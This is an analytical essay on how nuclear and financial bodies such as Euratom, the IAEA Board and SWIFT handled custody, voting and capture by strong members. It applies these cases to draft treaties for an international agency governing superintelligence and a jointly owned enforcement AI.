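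That is a generous margin, but the others would still be behind the state that moves first. Suppose A seizes its plant on 1 January, the others take over theirs on 1 March, and every plant needs twelve months to produce a useful stock of weapons. A then has its weapons two months before the others have theirs. Without plants of their own, the others might have been years behind. Spreading the plants therefore cuts A's head start to the time the others take to react, plus whatever A gains by preparing in secret. If A's engineers have already designed the bomb and made its other parts, A will need less than twelve months, while the others will still need the full twelve.

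The plan also did less for small countries. The board said that no major power would need to feel insecure, but a state without a plant would have to rely on a state that had one. Each extra plant would give another government something to seize. Proposals to spread an AI project's data centres among its members use the same reasoning as the plan. Each extra data centre for an enforcement AI would carry the same risk of seizure, though a captor might get useful work out of a data centre much sooner than out of a reactor.

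### Why the plan failed

The balance was supposed to come at the end of a long transition. The Authority's first big job would be to survey and control the world's uranium. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs, its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos until it handed them over or closed them on a schedule still to be negotiated. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

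The board treated the schedule as a separate matter for diplomats, since it would not affect how well the finished system worked. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. It wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it even harder to accept by demanding that no state could veto punishment for violations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

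A different schedule might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so it was already well into a weapons programme during the talks, and Stalin may never have intended to give it up. As a result, nobody has tested the siting argument in practice. Any joint system that starts out in the dominant member's buildings would face the same transition problem, because the others must trust that member most in the years before the balance exists.

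### What Euratom owns

In March 1957, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty set up a more limited form of common ownership, in which governments and companies kept the plants and the Community got legal title to some of the material inside.

According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France and West Germany disagreed until January 1957 over how much nuclear material Euratom should own. To break the deadlock, French negotiators offered to let members buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on terms different from those on the world market. In February, shortly before signing the treaty, the six governments agreed that Euratom would own only "special" fissile materials. These are chiefly plutonium and enriched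 uranium, and they don't include ore or natural uranium.

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly come into possession of them an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to the treaty's other obligations. A power company can therefore burn the fuel in its reactor, and it bears any gain or loss in the fuel's value. This leaves the Community with few of the rights and financial risks that an owner normally has.

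The treaty gives Euratom more power over supply. The Euratom Supply Agency opened in June 1960 under the supervision of the Commission, the Community's executive. It has a right of option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. Users report what they need, producers report what they can offer, and the Agency is supposed to match the two. A company therefore needs the Agency's consent to buy nuclear fuel lawfully, which makes the Agency a keyholder at the supply layer.

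Euratom's inspectors can enter the places where people handle the material, read the records and question the staff. If a company breaks the inspection rules, the Commission can warn it, withdraw assistance, put it under outside management for up to four months, or take the material away. The Commission relies on the member state concerned to enforce these penalties. The penalties also apply to whoever holds the material, so they offer little help if the government itself is behind the violation.

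Article 84 exempts from inspection material that a state is specially processing for defence, or has placed in a military establishment after such processing. Article 86 limits the Community's ownership to material subject to inspection, so material that leaves the inspection system for a weapons programme also leaves common ownership. The other members have no vote on this, although a foreign supplier may have sold the material on condition that nobody use it for weapons.

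The European Court of Justice later ruled that the Euratom treaty does not cover military installations, according to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The Commission had complained that Britain did not inform it of plans to decommission a military reactor in London. A charter for an enforcement AI with a similar exemption for national security would leave the host free to do what the other members fear most.

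### France goes around the Agency

France was the member best placed to defy Euratom. It was the only one of the six with nuclear weapons, which it first tested in 1960, and it built its own enrichment plant to avoid depending on the United States.

The dispute began with a gap in the treaty. Article 76 allowed the Council, where the national ministers vote, to confirm the supply rules after seven years, and called for new rules if it did not. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964, but the ministers had neither confirmed the rules nor reached the unanimous agreement needed for new ones. The French government concluded that the old rules had lapsed. It told French companies so in November 1965, according to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971), a Court legal officer's advice to the judges in the case that followed.

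The French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body close to the government, then made several deals without telling the Supply Agency. It contracted to import 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from a German centre at Kahl, 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company, and more plutonium from Canada. It also agreed to supply about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to an Italian nuclear agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the Italian plutonium alone would have been enough for 14.

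The Commission learned of the deals from inspection reports, mostly in 1968. It wrote to the French body in April 1969, opened formal proceedings in March 1970 and went to court a year later. French lawyers did not deny that the deals had bypassed the Agency. They argued that the supply rules had lapsed and that nobody had seriously applied them anyway. The treaty's drafters had expected a shortage of uranium, but there was plenty, and the United States was willing to sell enriched uranium. Since 1960, users had negotiated their own contracts for natural uranium, and a contract counted as the Agency's unless the Agency objected within eight days, which the French lawyers said it had never done. They added that no other member had suffered, and that the Commission should have sued the Council for failing to act.

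In *Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice rejected all of these arguments. It held that the member states had transferred real powers to permanent institutions and could take those powers back only under an express provision of the treaty. A change in the market might make the rules less necessary, but they were still binding, and the Commission did not have to prove that France had harmed anyone. France won only on a complaint about missing annual reports, which the court dismissed because France had published at least some of the information and the Commission had never asked for more.

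Lawyers saw the judgment as important well beyond nuclear fuel. Peter Brush, an attorney at the US Atomic Energy Commission, noted that the wording of Article 76 did not settle the question, and that the French and Italian versions were less clear than the German and Dutch ones. In *Permanence of Powers*, Brush read the decision to mean that even a subsidiary body such as the Supply Agency was permanent unless its charter provided otherwise.

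The judges' remedy was much weaker than the principle. They declared that France had broken the treaty and ordered it to pay the costs of the case, but they did not cancel the contracts or order France to give up the plutonium. France had a legal duty to comply, but the Court could not fine a state for ignoring a judgment until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, and it has never had police. France stayed in Euratom, and the supply rules remained in force. Complying also required little of France, since it only had to send its future contracts through an agency that seldom objected, and its weapons programme was exempt.

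### A say in guarding the material

In the late 1970s, governments were negotiating an international convention on protecting nuclear material from theft. In *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), known as Ruling 1/78, the European Court of Justice ruled that Euratom's members could not join the convention without the Community. Tony Benn, Britain's energy secretary, told Parliament that the Community would have to take part alongside its members (Hansard, 1979). He also said that the British government had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear material in Britain.

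The Community therefore took part in the negotiations, but the guards remained under national control. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection* (1979) describes the instructions ministers gave its officials. The Community could accept provisions on helping to recover stolen material only if such help clearly depended on a request from the state concerned. The final text of the convention also preserved each state's sovereign rights over the domestic use, storage and transport of nuclear material, apart from a few specific commitments. The Community legally owned the plutonium in a member state, but the convention gave it no right to send anyone to recover it uninvited.

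The Community also could not be a party before the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, so the Commission negotiated for arbitration as an alternative. The ruling gave the Community more influence over how its members joined the convention. The Commission wanted the Community and all its members to ratify it at the same time, which would have kept any member from going ahead alone.

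### The Agency and Russian fuel

The Supply Agency, which has 17 staff in Luxembourg, still concludes contracts for nuclear material, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*. Companies must also notify it of contracts for services such as enrichment and fuel fabrication, and it checks and acknowledges these contracts, according to World Nuclear News' *Euratom Supply Agency marks diamond anniversary*. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union has had a strong reason to use these powers to reduce its dependence on Russian fuel.

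In May 2025, the Commission adopted a roadmap for ending Russian energy imports. The Euratom Supply Agency welcomed it in its *ESA Annual Report 2024* (2025) as a clear direction for diversifying supply. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Commission intended to restrict new contracts for Russian uranium and enriched uranium that the Agency co-signs. The energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, then postponed the nuclear measures to deal with gas first. In November 2025, Europe.Table's *Russian uranium* (2025) reported a target of ending the dependence by the early 2030s at the latest. Abnett and Crellin reported in *EU's uncertain stance on Russian nuclear fuel holds back investments* that, as of August 2026, the Commission had still not proposed a phase-out.

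Russian enrichment deliveries meanwhile grew by about 12 percent in 2025, although Russia's market share fell. They rose from 2.45 million to 2.735 million separative work units (a measure of the effort that enrichment takes), according to Agency figures that S&P Global reported in June 2026. Russia also supplied 2,346 tonnes of natural uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

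The Agency can refuse to sign supply contracts, but its members depend on the fuel. *Russia's nuclear industry remains the EU's sanctions exception* (de Briant, 2026) attributes the exception to deep dependence on Russia, which supplies conversion and enrichment services as well as fuel for Soviet-designed reactors. If the Agency refused to sign, some power stations could run short before European plants could replace the supply. Yet the head of Urenco, a European enrichment company, told Abnett and Crellin that uncertainty about a ban was delaying investment in those plants. In June 2026 the Euratom Supply Agency's advisory committee revived its working group on security of supply.

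### What title achieved without custody

During the French case, the Commission argued that common supply, inspection and ownership each depended on the others. The French lawyers replied that inspection worked well by itself. The facts of the case support the French. Inspectors uncovered the deals, and they could have had the same access if the companies that used the material had owned it. Common ownership also did not get the plutonium back.

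Euratom's defenders can reply that the rules bound its members without custody, because the members needed one another. The Commission told the Court that contracts that bypassed the Agency's procedure were void, so a supplier that wants an enforceable contract has a reason to insist on the Agency's approval, even if the buyer's government does not. The six also shared a common market under the same judges. A French government that openly ignored the judges on uranium could expect its neighbours to ignore them on farm exports, from which France gained a great deal. Members also benefited from the Agency itself, since the judges found that its role in the 1958 agreement with the United States helped to guarantee users in every member state equal access to nuclear material.

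This explains well why France stayed and the rules survived. It is less informative about capture, because the treaty exempted the weapons programme France cared about most, and France had little to gain from leaving. West Germany's restraint is not strong evidence for common ownership either, because the country had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory.

If five states jointly owned an enforcement AI located in state A, their legal title would be most useful outside A. A chipmaker in C would have legal grounds to stop deliveries, and courts in B could seize payments to companies that helped A misuse the system, but neither measure would remove the guards from A's data centre. Such measures would also have to come much faster than Euratom's response to the French deals, which took almost 32 months from the Commission's first letter to the judgment.

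## The IAEA Board and AI agencies drafted on its model

A court and a common market united Euratom's members. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear plants around the world, has neither, and some of its members have bombed others. Its Board of Governors in Vienna decides what to do when inspectors find that a state has broken its promises. People who want an international agency for AI often take this Board as their model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In 2025 it published two draft agreements that borrow from the Board.

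### How the Board votes

The IAEA's Statute of 1956 provides for two kinds of seat on the Board, which has 35 members. Each year the outgoing Board fills 13 seats by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and the most advanced member of each world region not represented among the ten. The General Conference, where every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 governors for two-year terms, mostly by regional quota. Most elected members must step down after one term, but the leading nuclear states can stay as long as the Board considers them among the most advanced, and in practice they have kept their seats permanently.

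Each governor has one vote, so the United States has the same voting power on the Board as Niger. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, gave larger investors more voting power. Setting the size of the budget takes two-thirds of the members present and voting, and nearly everything else takes a simple majority. If all 35 vote, 18 can pass a resolution and 24 can pass a budget, so 12 can block a budget.

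The Board also needs a quorum of two-thirds, or 24 members, so 12 governors can block a decision by staying away, while voting it down would take 18.

### Where the veto comes in

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach and must report it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board can suspend nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These measures would have little effect on a state that built its own plants.

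The Security Council decides on sanctions and force. It has 15 members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Baruch tried to rule out this veto when he presented the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in June 1946. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the United Nations. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations and regarded the veto as its protection against an American majority. Acheson thought Baruch's demand added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules.

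The IAEA's founders left the veto in place at the punishment stage. A majority of the Board can find a state in breach over the objections of any great power, but a permanent member of the UN Security Council can still block the punishment, including punishment of itself. The Board has never faced that last case, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only at the sites they choose to offer.

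### Influence without extra votes

The United States has one of the Board's 35 votes, but it can influence the Agency in other ways, most of which the Statute allows.

The Agency bases its members' contributions on the UN scale, and the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget and makes large voluntary contributions. A member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions, so a rich state can withhold money for a long time and still vote. In September 1982, after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, the United States suspended its participation and its payments until the following year. In September 2025, diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had again raised the possibility of cutting funds, this time if the Conference passed an Iranian resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. Iran withdrew the resolution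 before a vote.

Financial pressure went further at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the organisation's budget, wanted the director-general, José Bustani, to leave. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, but by then he had a successor.

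A strong member can influence where inspectors look by supplying intelligence. The Statute asks each member for information that "in the judgement of the member" would be helpful, so each member decides what to hand over and when. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite photographs that pointed to hidden nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The inspectors had no satellites and would have known much less without such help. But a member is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself or its friends, and inspectors cannot follow up evidence they don't receive.

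A strong member could also capture an agency through its staff. Under the Statute, the Director General must put competence first in recruitment, but also give "due regard" to how much each member contributes. Staff may not take instructions from governments, and governments may not try to influence them. One member's capture of a separate UN commission showed how weak such a rule can be. The commission searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s and relied on experts lent by governments. *The Washington Post* reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used its teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the commission's knowledge. The UN replaced the commission with one that employed its own inspectors.

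### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

A dominant member can also act outside the agency. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. The IAEA returned to look for a nuclear weapons programme, while a new UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both reported to the Security Council, so the IAEA Board had no decision to make.

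The American case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme relied heavily on two claims. American officials said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa, and that aluminium tubes it had ordered were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. President Bush made both claims in a speech to Congress in January 2003. The IAEA received the documents behind the African claim only in February, and its staff soon recognised them as forgeries.

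On 7 March the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably for rockets. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, he had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its programme. Blix told the same meeting that his remaining work would take months.

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a further resolution to clear the way for war. By mid-March only Bulgaria had openly joined them, which gave them four of the nine votes they needed, and France had said it would vote against. They dropped the draft on 17 March. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards concluded that the country had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

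The United States did not need to capture the inspectorate, because it could invade without it. The other states had months of warning but no response that the United States feared enough to change its plans.

### Iran from June 2025 to November 2026

The Board did vote on Iran, and the United States and its allies won every time. The United States, Britain, France and Germany usually sponsor these resolutions together. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, Kitsell (2025), the British ambassador, introduced one on behalf of all four. They have only four votes, so they must persuade at least 14 other governments to be sure of winning.

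| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 | Censure for failing to cooperate |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | Finding of non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 | Demand for full compliance and information on the uranium stock |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 | Renewed demand for access |
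| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | Report to the Security Council |

USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* gives the count for 2024, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* gives the one for November 2025. Russia and China voted against all five resolutions, and from 2025 either Burkina Faso or Niger joined them. Each resolution would have passed even if every abstaining member had voted against it.

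The IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Agency had concluded that three undeclared sites belonged to a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board postponed its report to the Security Council and expressed support for talks between the United States and Iran. UN News (2025) reported that a new round of talks was due that Saturday and that rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating. DW reported that Iran responded to the resolution by announcing a new enrichment site.

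Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States later joined in. The resolution did not authorise an attack, and the rumours suggest Israel had prepared one before the vote. The finding may have made the attack easier to defend in public, but there is little reason to think it caused the attack.

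The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Before the strikes, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The current Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since. Action outside the Agency by one member and its ally thus deprived the whole membership of much of the information it had before.

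Later in 2025 the Security Council's old sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure known as snapback. The 2015 nuclear deal had lifted them on the condition that, if a party to the deal complained of serious violations, they would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025, according to a United Nations meeting record. A permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto the resolution to keep them lifted, but Russia and China could not veto their return because it required no resolution. This is one of the few cases in which governments have agreed in advance to let the veto be used against the accused state.

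Snapback worked better as a voting rule than as a way to settle the political dispute. Russia holds that the subject left the Council's agenda when the resolution behind the deal expired. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that Russia and China had blocked the Council's programme of work for March 2026 over the issue. Iran also rejects the restored sanctions as unlawful. The Board's November 2025 resolution led Iran to cancel an agreement with the Agency on how to resume inspections of the bombed sites.

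A new war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit Iranian nuclear facilities. The Board's June resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared stock for a year. In September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, 15 months after the finding of non-compliance. The Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) says one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (IntelliNews, 2026) says the referral does not itself impose sanctions.

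The Board had also reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3, with Russia and China in favour, and the Council went on to impose several rounds of sanctions. Russia and China both voted against the 2026 referral, and the Arms Control Association judged Council action unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Al-Monitor reported that the referral was widely regarded as symbolic when the Council met on 27 October (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

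Iran says the Board is blaming it for the effects of an attack it suffered. Its ambassador argued that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The four Western sponsors replied in November that, according to Grossi, there was no technical obstacle to access. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that Iran would not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume inspections when conditions allowed. The Agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

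### What an independent finding is worth

The Agency's defenders can reply that it kept its independence in both cases. The United States never got the finding it wanted on Iraq, and it failed to remove ElBaradei, whom the Board reappointed in 2005. On Iran, the Board found only that the country had failed to cooperate, not that it was building a bomb. Days after the Israeli attack began, Grossi said that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

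When an international body withholds approval for a war, the state that wanted it may have to pay more of the cost itself. The Security Council authorised the Gulf War of 1991, and other governments paid more than $50 billion of its cost of about $61 billion. The Council did not authorise the Iraq War of 2003, and the United States paid for most of it. Governments had other reasons to contribute in 1991, because Iraq had invaded Kuwait the year before, but the difference is so large that authorisation probably mattered too.

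Still, the United States accepted these consequences both times. An independent finding has the most effect on a state that needs something from the others, such as money, bases or votes. If A wanted to misuse an enforcement AI, it might need more from the other members than the United States needed from the IAEA, because the AI depends on data that they supply. They could then withhold the data as well as their approval. Withholding data would not stop A from switching the system off, or from misusing it if A already had a copy of the weights and enough data of its own.

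### A council with fifteen seats

MIRI's first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and make states report those above 10²² in advance. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor these sites, but they would stay on each state's territory and so in its custody, as nuclear plants under IAEA inspection do.

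The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and all parties to the treaty would elect the other ten by region. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. The council would need a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General, or to exempt safe uses of AI from the training limits. All other decisions would need a simple majority.

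The Executive Council has 15 members and a quorum of two-thirds, or ten. The draft lets a majority of members "present and voting" change technical rules, which takes eight votes if all 15 vote but only six if ten do. The five permanent members, voting together, would therefore need three allies in a full council but only one at a bare quorum. Surprise inspections need "a majority of the Executive Council", which presumably means eight votes however many members attend.

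As at the IAEA, members can also block decisions by staying away. Voting down a proposal in the full 15-member council takes eight members, but six can stop a meeting by leaving it short of its quorum of ten. Lowering the quorum would make boycotts harder, but it would also let fewer members pass a technical change at a thinly attended meeting. With the current quorum, six votes can be enough. With a quorum of eight, a boycott would take eight members, but five votes could pass a change. With a quorum of 12, passing a change would take at least seven votes, but four members could stop a meeting. Fining absent members or counting them as abstaining would avoid this trade-off.

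The permanent members' seats would be hard to remove later, because an amendment to the draft treaty fails if any party objects. The same rule applies to changes in voting procedures, although no party can veto the council's ordinary decisions.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps similar limits on training but proposes a very different council. Its only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any positive decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. They could later admit other members, each of which would also have a veto.

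| | IAEA Board | Fifteen-seat council | US–China council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to pass an ordinary decision if all vote | 18 of 35 | 8 of 15 | 2 of 2 |
| Votes needed at a bare quorum | 13 of 24 | 6 of 10, for technical changes | 2 of 2 |
| Members who can block in a full vote | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| Members who can block by staying away | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the Board of Governors, but its small membership and vetoes make it closer to the permanent members of the Security Council. They justify this design by arguing that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. The United States and China would also each use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely on an international staff that it distrusts.

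Either of the two governments could also veto any medium-sized training run in the coalition. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing. If a French laboratory wanted to train a medical model of that size, either government could stop it, and France would have no vote. Under the fifteen-seat draft, a run would count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline.

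This arrangement protects the United States and China from each other fairly well, because neither can turn the council against the other. It protects other states much less against the two acting together, though some of them have leverage through the supply chain. Taiwan, for example, produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that it join through a special arrangement, as it does for nuclear inspections. It would then have no seat on the council but would control the supply of chips that both members need.

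### The Director-General's thirty days

If delay would create a security risk, both drafts let the Director-General change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research without waiting for the council. Any such change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The Director-General's power to lower the computing limit is meant to keep up with sudden discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what previously took 7.2 × 10²⁴. The Director-General could restore the old level of safety the same day by lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³.

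However, the wording also lets the Director-General loosen the rules. A site with the power of 100,000 H100 chips, working at 40 percent of its rated speed, performs 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in a month. If a Director-General loyal to A raised the limit on a security pretext, A could complete a run a hundred times the normal size before the change lapsed after 30 days. A safer version would let him only tighten limits, and would bar him from reissuing a lapsed change without a vote.

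The fifteen-seat council could recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. With all 15 voting, that takes ten votes, so six members could keep him in office. In the US–China council, removing him would presumably need both governments' consent, since it is a positive decision. Each government could then protect a Director-General who favoured it. But the same rule lets the other government block such a person's appointment, so he is unlikely to get the job.

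The power lapses by default, which helps anyone who wants to obstruct. If the Director-General tightens the rules against A's wishes, A and five allies can restore the old rules by boycotting the fifteen-seat council for a month. In the US–China council, a single veto can restore them.

### Who carries out protective actions

Neither proposed agency would have troops. In the fifteen-seat draft, the council can demand extra monitoring, order a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Any party may also take such action without asking the council if there is credible evidence that someone is building or about to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The targets can include states that never joined.

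Under the draft, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards, and if it finds one unjustified, it can respond as it would to any other breach.

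This answers Baruch's objection, since no veto protects the violator. The draft's reasoning is that a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states cannot wait for a vote. The speed of training partly supports this. The ordinary dispute procedure gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, the site with 100,000 chips could perform 17 times as much computation as the limit allows. That would not necessarily be dangerous, because the limit is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already took about four times as much computation as the limit allows.

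But the attacker judges its own evidence before anyone else does. In January 2003 the United States considered its evidence on Iraq credible, and inspectors needed until March to discredit the main nuclear claims. Under the fifteen-seat draft, a state in that position could have attacked in January and faced a review afterwards. Inspectors might then have struggled to establish what the attacked site had contained, as they have in Iran since June 2025.

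Scher and colleagues also leave enforcement to the member states, which would start with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to other means of disrupting the project. They acknowledge that a violator could break out of the agreement very quickly if AI chips still exist. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

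In both drafts, the right to enforce is worth most to the strongest states. A could destroy a data centre in E with little fear of the consequences. E would have the same legal right against A, but it would have to rely on A's promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, and a state that is already breaking the treaty may not keep that promise. If either the United States or China broke the treaty, enforcement would probably fall to the other, which would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state. Acheson thought no voting rule could remove this problem.

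## SWIFT and American pressure on a jointly owned network

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, can do more to a target than the IAEA Board, which can report a state but take very little away from it. Banks use SWIFT's network to send each other payment instructions, and a bank that loses its connection has great difficulty moving money abroad. Governments have used disconnection as a sanction, mainly against Iran and Russia. SWIFT is therefore a fair test for joint control of an enforcement AI, because many countries share control of a system that can act directly against its target.

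SWIFT carries only messages. If an Italian importer owes money to a Korean factory, the importer's bank sends a message that leads another bank to credit the factory's account, and the banks settle the payment between themselves. European banks founded the network in 1973 to replace telex. According to SWIFT, it now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories.

### Who governs the network

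SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law. About 2,400 financial institutions own it and elect its 25 directors, who represent banks, not governments. Under SWIFT's governance rules, shares are allocated according to use of the network. The banks of each of the top six countries by shareholding can propose two directors, those of each of the next ten can propose one, and those of the remaining countries can propose up to three between them. No country's banks can propose more than two directors on their own, so a majority requires directors from at least seven countries.

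The European Central Bank and the central banks of the G-10, a group of eleven rich countries, oversee SWIFT, with Belgium's central bank in the lead. A wider forum includes the central banks of China, India and Russia. The overseers look mainly at security and reliability. They can make recommendations, but SWIFT notes that their oversight does not mean they approve what it does. On paper, then, the United States has little chance of controlling the network.

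### Subpoenas to the American data centre

Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages at two operating centres, one in Europe and one in the United States. Each centre stored messages for 124 days in case banks lost data or had a dispute. SWIFT carried 2.5 billion messages in 2005, including 1.6 billion for Europe. At that rate, the American centre held roughly 850 million messages at any time, most of them European.

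After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding messages from SWIFT's American centre to trace terrorists' money. It used administrative subpoenas, which are orders from a government official to hand over information. SWIFT had complied with 64 of them by late 2006, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), a report by the EU's data-protection authorities. The subpoenas covered whole countries for periods of up to several weeks, including messages between banks inside the EU. SWIFT copied the messages into a US-owned "black box", where Treasury staff searched them. SWIFT had negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use the data.

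The G-10 central banks learned of the transfers in 2002. They decided that the matter fell outside their role, and many of them believed that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling privacy authorities. The public found out from newspapers in June 2006, more than four years after the transfers began.

Belgium's privacy commission called the transfers a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European data-protection principles. The Article 29 Working Party also found them unlawful, and added that SWIFT could have foreseen the subpoenas when it chose to keep a full copy in the United States. SWIFT objected in *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* that the subpoenas were mandatory, that it had obtained unusual protections, and that only governments could define the boundary between security and privacy. In 2008 the Belgian commission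 reversed its conclusion and cleared the company, according to SWIFT (2010).

### What moving the messages changed

In January 2010 SWIFT split its network into two zones and began processing and storing messages sent within the European zone only at centres in the EU and Switzerland, where American subpoenas had no direct force. The United States therefore needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving those messages.

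The governments had negotiated an interim agreement in 2009. But the Lisbon Treaty had just given the European Parliament new powers over such agreements, and Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, as Hunton's *European Parliament Rejects the SWIFT Agreement* reports. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August. For seven months, the Treasury had to rely on slower judicial channels for new data from the European centres.

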